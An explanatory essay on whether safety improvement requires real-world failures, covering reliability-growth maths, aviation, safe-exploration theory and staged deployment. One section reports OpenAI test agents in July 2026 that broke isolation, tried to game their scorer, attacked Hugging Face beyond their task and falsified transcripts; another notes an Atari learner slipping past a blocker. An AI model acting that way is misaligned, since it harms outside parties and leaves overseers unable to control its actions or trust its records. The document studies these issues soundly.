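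The conclusion combines the claims that improvement requires some failures, that it requires many, and that the failures have to happen in real use rather than in a laboratory or simulator. Each could be true without the next, and none implies that a failure has to hurt anyone.

### Petroski and Wildavsky

The engineer Henry Petroski made the best-known case for learning from failure in his 1985 book *To Engineer Is Human*. The Los Angeles Times review *Fail-Succeed Paradox Plays a Role in Engineers’ Design* describes how engineers find out why a bridge, an aircraft or a toaster broke and strengthen the weak part. Success can lead to weaker designs, because it tempts designers to trim their safety margins.

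*Success Through Failure* (Petroski, 2013) illustrates both effects with suspension bridges. By the mid-19th century, wind had brought down many of them, and British engineers turned to other, very expensive designs for railways. John Roebling studied the collapses instead. He concluded that a bridge needed a heavy deck, stiffening trusses and extra cables to limit movement, and in 1854 he completed one across the Niagara Gorge that carried trains. Later designers copied the look of his successful bridges but gradually left out the cables, the trusses and finally the weight. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in 1940 with a long, narrow and shallow deck. Four months later, it twisted in the wind for some hours and fell.

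Roebling learned from the failures of other people's bridges, combined with an understanding of what wind does to a deck. Engineers also had warnings before the Tacoma collapse, because two bridges that opened in 1939 had begun to sway in the wind, but they disagreed about the cause. With a better theory, they could have learned what they needed from bridges that were still standing.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more concerned with what people lose by refusing to risk failure. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against error. Nobody knows in advance how something new will turn out, so this rule would stop everything new, and he thought it would have stopped the steam engine. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote, and with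 fewer trials, more existing errors stay uncorrected. Trying to prove that no harm will occur also uses up resources that people could spend on recovering from surprises.

Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, the book argues that a society discovers hazards while they are still small by letting many people take small risks. Avoiding one risk can also increase another. If needless precautions make flying more expensive, more people will drive, which is more dangerous.

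In 1979 Wildavsky wanted a balance in which people take precautions against the most likely and the most dangerous failures and correct the rest as they occur. His argument is therefore strongest where errors are small and other people can learn from them. The American think tank AEI (2024) used it against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and criticised the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. But the bill was mainly about catastrophes, which Wildavsky thought people should try to prevent in advance.

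### How quickly repairs reduce failures

Software engineers have worked out how much a program improves if programmers simply fix each fault when it appears. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit from very little information. They assume that a program starts with *N* faults, that each causes failures at its own constant rate λ, and that programmers remove a fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure.

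The chance that a fault has not yet shown itself after *T* hours of use is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. If it is still there, it adds λ to the program's failure rate, so its expected contribution is:

λe<sup>−λ*T*</sup>

A fault that causes frequent failures will almost certainly be gone by then, and one that rarely causes a failure adds little. The worst case lies in between. The derivative of the expression with respect to λ is (1 − λ*T*)e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, which is zero when λ = 1/*T*. At that rate the contribution is 1/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, so for all *N* faults together:

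expected failure rate after *T* hours ≤ *N*/(e*T*)

For a program with 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 0.0037 failures an hour, or about one every 270 hours. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion hours would take about 37 billion hours of use. The airline association IATA (2026) counted 38.7 million flights in 2025. At that level of traffic, if every flight ran the program for two hours, reaching 37 billion hours would take about 475 years.

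The program may do better than the limit, which is exact only if every fault has the rate 1/*T*. If the faults' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true figure is about a quarter of the limit, but that still leaves nearly nine billion hours.

A hundred faults is a realistic number. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) reported that good practice at the time left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of code, or up to 100 in a program of 100,000 lines. The British company Praxis had about four in a smart-card project of that size. Starting with four faults instead of 100 lowers the limit by a factor of 25, the same reduction that 25 times as many hours of use would give. Careful programming can therefore replace a lot of learning from failure.

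Real projects break some of the assumptions. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, but in the long run this barely changes the limit, because developers are likely to find and remove the new fault too. A change in how people use the program matters more. In one family of telephone exchanges that Bishop and Bloomfield examined, reliability fell again after long use, apparently because new exchanges with different settings or traffic had come into service. Waymo's cars similarly had new problems when they began to use freeways.

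AI systems fit the theory less well than ordinary programs do. In the theory, removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, but retraining a neural network changes its responses to many inputs, for better or worse. The network may also not have a definite number of separate faults. For such systems, the formula is only a rough guide to how repair slows down.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

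Improvement slows down because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130 failures, it was 1,054. By this measure, reliability grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

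In 1984, Edward Adams analysed design faults that IBM's customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. About a third were so rare that each would cause a failure on a given machine only about once in 5,000 years. IBM learned of them because many customers ran the same software, and across 1,000 machines such a fault would cause a failure about once every five years.

Suppose a program has 33 such faults. On a single machine, they would together cause one failure in about 150 years, which most owners would never notice. In a fleet of 4,500 machines that run all the time, they would cause 30 failures a year. Fixing any one fault would prevent about one failure a year.

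Very rare faults may not even be worth fixing. Suppose a repair removes a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years, but has a 1% chance of introducing one that causes a failure once a year. On average, it removes 0.0002 failures a year and adds 0.01, which is 50 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate, and that the only apparent way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Waiting for failures and then fixing the faults behind them is therefore a poor way to deal with very rare faults, even when each failure is harmless.

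### Can developers fix a long tail one problem at a time?

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Rohin Shah debated this question online. Wentworth argued that fixing problems as they come up cannot work when most of the risk is in the long tail. He imagined a fire insurance company whose losses follow a power law with such a heavy tail that the average loss is infinite. The company studies every big fire and prevents others of that kind, until it has eliminated 95% of all fires. Its expected loss is still infinite because the fires that matter most are too rare to have happened yet, and the smaller fires that served as warnings no longer occur.

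Several readers objected that no real insurer can lose an infinite amount. Wentworth agreed that the size of single events is usually limited, but said that the difficulty normally comes from the sheer number of unrelated rare problems. In his example, a self-driving car has 100 subsystems, and any six could interact in some new and harmful way. He put the number of places where problems could occur at 100<sup>6</sup>, or a trillion. If each set of six counts only once, the number is about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix individually. If the car fails on one trip in 100 and 30% of its failures are of this kind, it will still fail on about one trip in 333 after its developers have fixed everything else, and further repairs will hardly change that.

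Bishop and Bloomfield's formula supports this reasoning. If only one in 1,000 of those 1.2 billion combinations contained a fault, the car would have 1.2 million faults, and guaranteeing less than one failure per 1,000 hours could take up to 440 million hours. They note that with infinitely many, infinitely small faults, repairs would not reduce the failure rate.

But a large number of possible problems does not make them likely. Most combinations of subsystems work together without trouble. Another participant in the debate thought that a car that is safe on 99% of trips would fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The 30% in Wentworth's example is an assumption, and developers would have to measure the real share, for instance by checking how many of their latest failures resemble earlier ones.

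Shah replied that large technology companies release software with bugs, fix problems as they appear, and still create enormous value. Wentworth answered that this works because their bugs rarely kill anyone. If even one in 100 did, he said, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business.

Shah accepted that many products are worth little until they are very reliable, but thought that most uses have a threshold failure rate. For example, a product might win 1% of its potential market with a failure rate of 0.1%, half of it at 0.01% and nearly all of it at 0.001%. Repairs can reach such a threshold without removing every rare failure, and how many they must remove depends on the use. The two largely disagreed about how low the threshold is for the most important uses of AI.

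Shah also argued that a system that generalises well, applying what it has learned to new situations, can handle rare cases it has never met. People can often do a new job after a short explanation, and tend to notice when they can't. He still expected AI systems to make stupid mistakes, some of which might kill people. He was more hopeful about avoiding a system that skilfully works against people, because such a system would have to generalise well and so should cope with rare cases.

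Wentworth answered that a system's abilities may generalise well while its aims generalise badly. It could understand an unfamiliar situation perfectly and still pursue something its developers did not want. Shah found this plausible, and both thought the outcome was uncertain. Wentworth saw at least a 20% chance that advanced AI would have suitable aims without any special solution.

Much of the disagreement is about how many cases a single repair covers. Teaching a car to handle one unusual junction removes one rare problem, while teaching it to slow down whenever it cannot interpret a scene could remove thousands, including some that nobody has thought of. Waymo's repeated attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes suggest that broad repairs are hard to make, even for a kind of situation the company had foreseen.

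### Did aviation become safe by crashing?

Commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to Downer's (2017) review of *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae's study of airline safety. At that rate, there would have been about 39,000 fatal accidents in 2025, assuming flights averaged 1,000 miles, but IATA counted eight.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a passenger's risk of dying on each commercial flight they board has roughly halved every decade worldwide, according to MIT News' *Study*.

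| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Crashes contributed to this improvement. The authorities grounded Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, after several catastrophic accidents. According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), the makers of the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8 used the lessons of these accidents to give their aircraft fail-safe features. Like Roebling with his bridges, they learned from others' failures. Another National Academies report found that problems with aircraft already in service have often led to better rules for approving new designs.

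But progress did not slow as crashes became rare. Barnett says the risk is still falling by about 7% a year, although there were only about six fatal accidents a year between 2021 and 2025. If airlines had needed frequent fatal accidents to learn from, the improvement should have slowed. However, traffic grew over the same decades, so airlines also gained more experience from flights without fatal accidents.

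People also learn little from crashes unless someone investigates them and publishes the results. For accidents between 2019 and 2023, IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the reports as an international convention requires. In Africa the figure was 19%, and African airlines also had the highest accident rate of any region. Poor investigation may not be the main reason for that rate, since runways, aircraft and training also differ between regions, but the regions with the most accidents per flight have not become the safest.

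The sociologist John Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that experience in real use was essential to making jets reliable, because tests and calculations before an aircraft enters service cannot establish reliability as high as jets have achieved. In his view, manufacturers reach that level by changing their designs slowly and learning from the service records of large numbers of nearly identical aircraft. He doubts that builders of nuclear reactors can do the same, because there are too few reactors and their designs vary too much. AI developers can learn from heavy use, since a popular model handles more requests in a day than there are airline flights in a year, but a model's design does not stay the same for long.

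Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give more credit to work done in advance. Before building a flight-control system, engineers carry out a hazard analysis to look for circumstances that could lead to harm. They then write requirements to prevent or limit each hazard, and check that the finished system meets them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a mistake in that last check, and the errors have instead been in the requirements.

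Their main example is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and the designers had not dealt properly with the danger that the sensor would fail. Sensor failure is one of the most ordinary hazards in engineering, so nobody needed a crash to discover it. Still, as Bloomfield and Rushby say, these methods draw on long experience, and part of that experience came from earlier accidents.

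### Learning before anyone gets hurt

Airlines learn a lot from near misses. In January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty, as Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing, and they learned as much about this as they would have after a fatal crash.

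Airlines also collect reports of smaller problems and look for trends. In IATA's shared database, reports of false satellite-navigation signals, which can give an aircraft the wrong position, rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Pilots can usually use other instruments instead, so airlines and governments have time to act before the problem causes a disaster.

The door panel and the navigation equipment both failed, so learning from near misses supports the claim that improvement requires failures, but not that it requires accidents. Near misses also provide more information than accidents, because they usually have similar causes and are much more common. They can't help with a fault whose first visible effect is a disaster.

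Engineers can also cause failures on purpose. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards in a test building until they broke, at 154% of the greatest load it expected in service. Engine makers release a fan blade at full speed to check that the casing contains it. The parts really fail, but the engineers choose when and where. Engineers can simulate dangers that they cannot reproduce safely, within the limits on accuracy described earlier.

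Any test may differ from real use in some way that matters. Downer calls this the problem of relevance, and notes that engineers who tested American ballistic missiles privately doubted how far the results would apply to a real launch. Nobody can list every difference between a test and real use in advance, so some faults will appear only in service. This is the best argument that improvement needs failures in real use. It applies most strongly to making an already very reliable system more reliable, because tests can find most of the common faults.

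### Failing in training

AI systems can fail far more often than aircraft without hurting anyone, because they do much of their learning in training. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go through reinforcement learning, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. One side lost each game, so the program lost 4.9 million times, using computing power but hurting no one.

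One common way to train language models depends on some attempts failing. The model attempts the same problem several times, say eight, and the software compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all eight succeed, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight fail.

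If the model succeeds half the time, about 99% of such groups contain both successes and failures. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% do, and almost all the computing used on that problem teaches it nothing. Developers can respond by finding harder problems, which is easy in mathematics or programming but difficult for dangerous situations on the road. So reinforcement learning needs many failures and has diminishing returns like those of ordinary debugging, but the failures do not have to happen in real use.

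Learning to predict text depends less on failure. If a language model gives the right next word a probability of 80%, it already ranks that word first, but training will still raise the probability. The model can also learn from accounts of others' mistakes, as Roebling did.

Failures in training stay harmless only if the system cannot affect the outside world. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. What a system learns from its failures must also carry over to real use. Lessons from simulated Go carry over because the simulated game is the same as the real one, but lessons from simulated driving may not, because no simulator reproduces a city street exactly.

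### Failures that nobody notices

People can't learn from a failure they don't notice. A crashed aircraft is hard to miss, but several people may handle a well-written medical summary without noticing a false statement in it. The central worry in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) is that plausible errors like this weaken people's ability to correct them. Users who get a long run of satisfactory answers come to rely on the system too much and check it less, so a rare serious error is more likely to go unnoticed. The paper sets out a framework and does not measure how common this is.

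The theory of software repair gives a rough idea of the cost. Bishop and Bloomfield showed that if each fault has to cause *d* failures on average before anyone identifies and fixes it, the limit on the failure rate becomes *d* times as high:

expected failure rate after *T* hours ≤ *dN*/(e*T*)

If users notice only one failure in 20, the program with 100 faults needs up to 200,000 hours of use instead of 10,000 before its limit falls to 0.0037 failures an hour. Its developers learn nothing from most of the failures during that time. Better reporting, or spot checks by people who did not produce the work, can reduce *d* without causing extra failures.

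## Can trial and error be made safe when some errors cannot be undone?

A developer who notices a failure can repair the system and try again, unless the failure is an irreversible error, meaning one whose harm cannot be undone. A program that loses a game of Go can start another, but if a surgical robot kills a patient, later successful operations do not undo the death.

### Why a falling average is not enough

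Many learning algorithms have a mathematical guarantee that their average number of errors per step will shrink towards zero. A typical guarantee limits the total number of errors in *T* steps to about √*T*. This allows about 1,000 errors in a million steps and 10,000 in 100 million, so the total keeps growing even as the average falls. That is acceptable for a program that recommends films, but the guarantee is of little use if one of the errors can be fatal.

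Small risks add up over many trials. If each trial has a one-in-10,000 chance of an irreversible error, the chance of completing 10,000 trials without one is about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per trial would have to be about one in a million.

For a 99% chance of surviving them all, the risk per trial would have to be about one in a million.

A learner that becomes safer with each trial must do so fast enough to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose the risk is 1/2 on the first trial, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving *n* trials is then 1/(*n* + 1), which falls towards zero even though each trial is safer than the last. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below one half. A learner has some chance of surviving forever only if its risks add up to a finite total.

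Researchers usually avoid the problem of irreversible errors by assuming that a learner can recover from every error. Some reset the learner to its starting point at regular intervals. Others compare it only with the best possible performance from its current position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner that has ruined its prospects counts as a success by this standard, because nothing it could do from then on would be any better.

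A choice between two untried actions illustrates the difficulty. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. The learner has seen nothing that indicates which is which, and it cannot switch after trying one. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without other information, such as prior knowledge or advice from a person it can ask.

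### The danger of trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents that learn from rewards. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it is guaranteed to eventually do about as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. They showed that, with probability 1, such an agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their only assumption is that the real environment does not offer nearly perfect rewards forever.

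An agent that must do well in every possible environment can never give up an action for good. Suppose it has tried something ten times with bad results. There is a possible environment that would have looked exactly the same so far, but in which the eleventh try brings perfect rewards from then on. The agent must do well there too, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later try. If some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *k* tries is at most 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, which approaches zero as *k* grows. The agent can escape this only by losing the ability to take that course of action. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself.

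As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but becoming optimal in this sense would have required him to.

The theorem depends on a very demanding requirement, that the agent would eventually perform perfectly in every conceivable world. Nobody needs that from a surgical robot. An agent that weighs probabilities can decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues work through an example in which one does. It may then miss something better, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for staying alive. The theorem rules out safe learning only for an agent that keeps every possibility open.

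Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from handing over control, the more likely it is to do so. They proved that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over falls to zero. But Mentee is an idealisation, because it has to weigh every hypothesis about the world that a computer could represent, which no real computer can do.

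### When a learner can ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, found conditions under which a less idealised learner can be safe. At each of *T* steps, their learner meets a situation *x*. It either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of getting through that step without an irreversible error. The learner has to survive every step, so its goal is to maximise the product of the payoffs:

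μ<sub>1</sub> × μ<sub>2</sub> × … × μ<sub>*T*</sub>

Multiplying a payoff of 0.9999 across 10,000 steps gives the same 37% as before. A single fatal step, with a payoff of zero, makes the whole product zero, whereas in a sum or an average the other 9,999 excellent steps could make up for it.

The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its "regret" is the mentor's product minus its own. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of surviving and the learner a 90% chance, the regret is 0.09. Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted the regret to approach zero as runs get longer. They also wanted the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero, so that it eventually manages almost alone.

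They assume that similar situations call for similar actions. More exactly, if the learner is in situation *x* and does what the mentor would do in situation *x*′, the effect on its chance of survival is limited by the distance between the two:

|μ(*x*, mentor's action in *x*) − μ(*x*, mentor's action in *x*′)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

The constant *L* measures how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations become less alike.

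Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any learner that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps has a regret approaching 1. This means the learner is almost certain to make an irreversible error, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

For example, suppose every situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to one in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to predict the others. A learner that runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It therefore takes the risky action about 450,000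 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of survival is about e<sup>−11.25</sup>, or one in 77,000.

Asking in all 10,000 sections would solve this case and take only 1% of the steps. But any learner whose share of steps spent asking shrinks to zero will fail on some longer run with more and narrower sections.

The second theorem is positive, and it adds the assumption that the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known set of policies simple enough to identify from examples. Suppose the mentor always brakes when an obstacle is nearer than some fixed distance. A learner that sees the mentor brake at 20 metres can infer that the mentor would also brake at 10, so the learner can apply one answer to many cases, whereas in the coin-toss example each answer covers only one.

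A standard measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the braking rule, because no rule of this kind brakes at the longer of two distances but not at the shorter one. With the coin tosses it equals the number of sections, which can grow without limit. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated in a few places. A stricter condition on the set of policies removes the second requirement.

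Under these assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works. It gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following, asks the mentor questions at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each mistake can be. Together they bring both the regret and the share of situations in which the learner asks down towards zero.

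A learner that only has to avoid disaster may not be much use. A car, for example, can avoid crashing by never leaving the garage. The 2025 paper extended the result to learners that also have to earn rewards. It compares the learner's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same position and live with the consequences of their own actions. If the mentor reached Heaven and the learner reached Hell, the learner would earn less at every later step. Plaut and colleagues proved that the average gap can still shrink to zero while the learner asks the mentor for help less and less often. Their learner never gets a reset, and the number of possible situations can be infinite.

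The number of questions grows roughly as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only the trend.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | In a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

A learner that needs 100 numbers to describe a street would ask questions almost constantly. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, though starting it with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

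They also assume that the learner can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually means about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, the learner would have to treat the two spots as very different. Nobody has a method that reliably detects unfamiliar situations, and Plaut and colleagues call finding one a major open problem.

The theorems also guarantee only that the learner will be almost as safe as its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for tasks where no safe mentor exists.

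### Making mistakes in a simulator

Developers can make many errors reversible by letting a system make them where they do no harm. A car that crashes in a simulator can start again a moment later. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) identifies the main weakness of this approach. For many tasks, nobody can simulate people accurately, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

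People are hard to simulate partly because they change their behaviour in response to the system. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop, more of them may step into the road. A simulator built from older recordings would contain only pedestrians who had not yet learned this.

A system can also start by imitating people instead of acting at random, which makes its first attempts much safer. But any difference between the system and the people it copies can still lead to a dangerous action, and later training by trial and error can introduce new differences.

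### A test that did harm outside the laboratory

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also supposed to operate where their mistakes could do no harm. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and more than half of them joined the attack. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR later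 concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening, so human oversight could not stop it. Developers rely on records to learn from a failure, but the records were not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

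METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and left most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The investigation concentrated on one week and did not cover related incidents before and after it. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. The counts are therefore approximate, but a test certainly harmed a company that had no part in it, and OpenAI could not undo the break-in by restarting the test.

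The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least to review the companies' own investigations.

### A person who can step in

Learner drivers practise on real roads with an instructor who can take over. Saunders and colleagues tried the same arrangement with AI systems learning three Atari video games. They chose one outcome in each game to treat as a disaster: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

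A person watched each learner for about four and a half hours and replaced every forbidden action with a safe one before it took effect. The researchers then trained a second AI system, the "blocker", to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the learners still came to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At that lower rate, a learner with only one life would still have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 frames.

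An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed badly. The learner could repeat the first level, where points were easier to get, by dying at the right moment. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its enemy to kill it. The blocker did not detect the danger there. The learner got past the blocker without planning to, because it tried many things at random and training reinforced the ones that worked.

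The researchers also tried punishing the learner for forbidden actions without blocking them. In Pong, it learned to avoid the forbidden zone most of the time but never stopped going back. As training continued, it partly forgot what it had learned about the zone, and its probability of entering swung between one in a billion and 30%. It needed an occasional disaster as a reminder, so this method is unsuitable when errors cannot be undone.

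Supervision takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues calculated it as:

time = seconds per observation × observations per dangerous one × dangerous examples needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The second number was low because an untrained learner often tries forbidden actions. Once the learner had improved, only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break.

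These learners were small by today's standards and started out knowing nothing, whereas current models start out knowing a great deal and may need fewer examples. The formula still applies to current models, and a safer system gives its supervisor fewer chances to see its mistakes. The experiment also included only disasters that a person could prevent at the last moment. Some mistakes become fatal long before anyone can see the consequences. In Pong, the error that loses a point can come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

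### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies cannot put a person in every car and still save the cost of a driver. Their cars instead contact remote assistants when they are unsure. Koopman thinks that, outside very restricted conditions, robotaxis are not currently viable without such assistants. He lists four conditions for the arrangement to be safe:

- The car has to know when to ask. An assistant cannot help a car that is overconfident and never calls.
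- The assistant has to understand what is going on, including what happened before the call. A live picture may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. It may take tens of seconds just to understand the scene, and a company may not allow its assistants to move a car remotely.
- The assistant must rarely make mistakes, because the car usually has no way to correct them. In the school-bus violation of January 12, the car asked the right question and received the wrong answer.

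Plaut and colleagues also had to assume the first condition in their theorems. A car that requests help too often is safer but needs more assistants, while one that requests it too rarely will sometimes act alone when it should not.

Companies can also run out of assistants. Koopman warns that a power cut or an earthquake could confuse a large number of cars at once. Suppose a company has 100 assistants on duty and each request takes two minutes. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but if 1,000 cars call at once, the last ones will wait 18 minutes for help. A company that planned for the average number of calls would have too few assistants in such an emergency.

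### Releasing a system in stages

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps and widening its use only if the results so far are good enough. A driverless taxi company might carry only its employees at first, then open the service in one district, then in a whole city. A failure at an early stage affects few people, and the company can stop the rollout.

How much protection this gives depends on how quickly the stages grow. Suppose a system has completed *n* trips without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the next stage consists of *m* trips, the number of failures to expect could be as high as:

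3*m*/*n*

A company that has had no failures could therefore face up to 30 in its next stage if that stage has ten times as many trips as the company has completed so far. To keep that figure at or below one, each stage could add at most a third as many trips as the company had already completed. Starting from 1,000 trips, the company would need about 48 stages to reach a billion.

An expected figure of one is far too high for an irreversible error that nobody could accept even once. To keep it below 0.01, the company can add only one trip at each stage for every 300 already completed, and it would need more than 4,000 stages to reach a billion trips. Staged deployment is therefore useful for limiting failures that people can survive and learn from, but it is a poor way to rule out a single disaster. The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, although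 each new stage tends to change both.

Some problems appear only in large fleets. Ten stalled robotaxis in a power cut are a nuisance, but 1,000 could block ambulances, and no trial with ten cars would reveal this. Koopman attributes the recent increase in worrying incidents to fleet growth, because more cars in more cities meet more edge cases. He wants companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story.

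Staged deployment also does not prevent harm that occurs before the first stage. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. A system that can act on the outside world poses a risk from the moment its developers first run it, so they need safeguards in place by then.

### The cost of waiting

All these precautions take time, and delay can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many Americans would die if regulators kept self-driving cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

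They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how quickly people adopt them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any scenario. At best the two policies led to similar numbers of deaths, and at worst waiting cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail:

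| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | by 2035 | by 2040 |
| They account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves assume that the cars learn from experience on the road, so wider use makes them safer sooner. But in these two scenarios, early release puts cars on sale 20 years sooner and makes them nearly perfect only about five years sooner. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving people more time to switch to safer cars, and less from what the cars learn by failing.

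Kalra and Groves assume in their model that the first cars are 10% safer. Regulators would find this very hard to confirm in advance, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that it takes 11 billion miles of driving to show even a 20% lower death rate. If the cars were in fact 10% more dangerous, early release would cause more deaths until they improved. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety.

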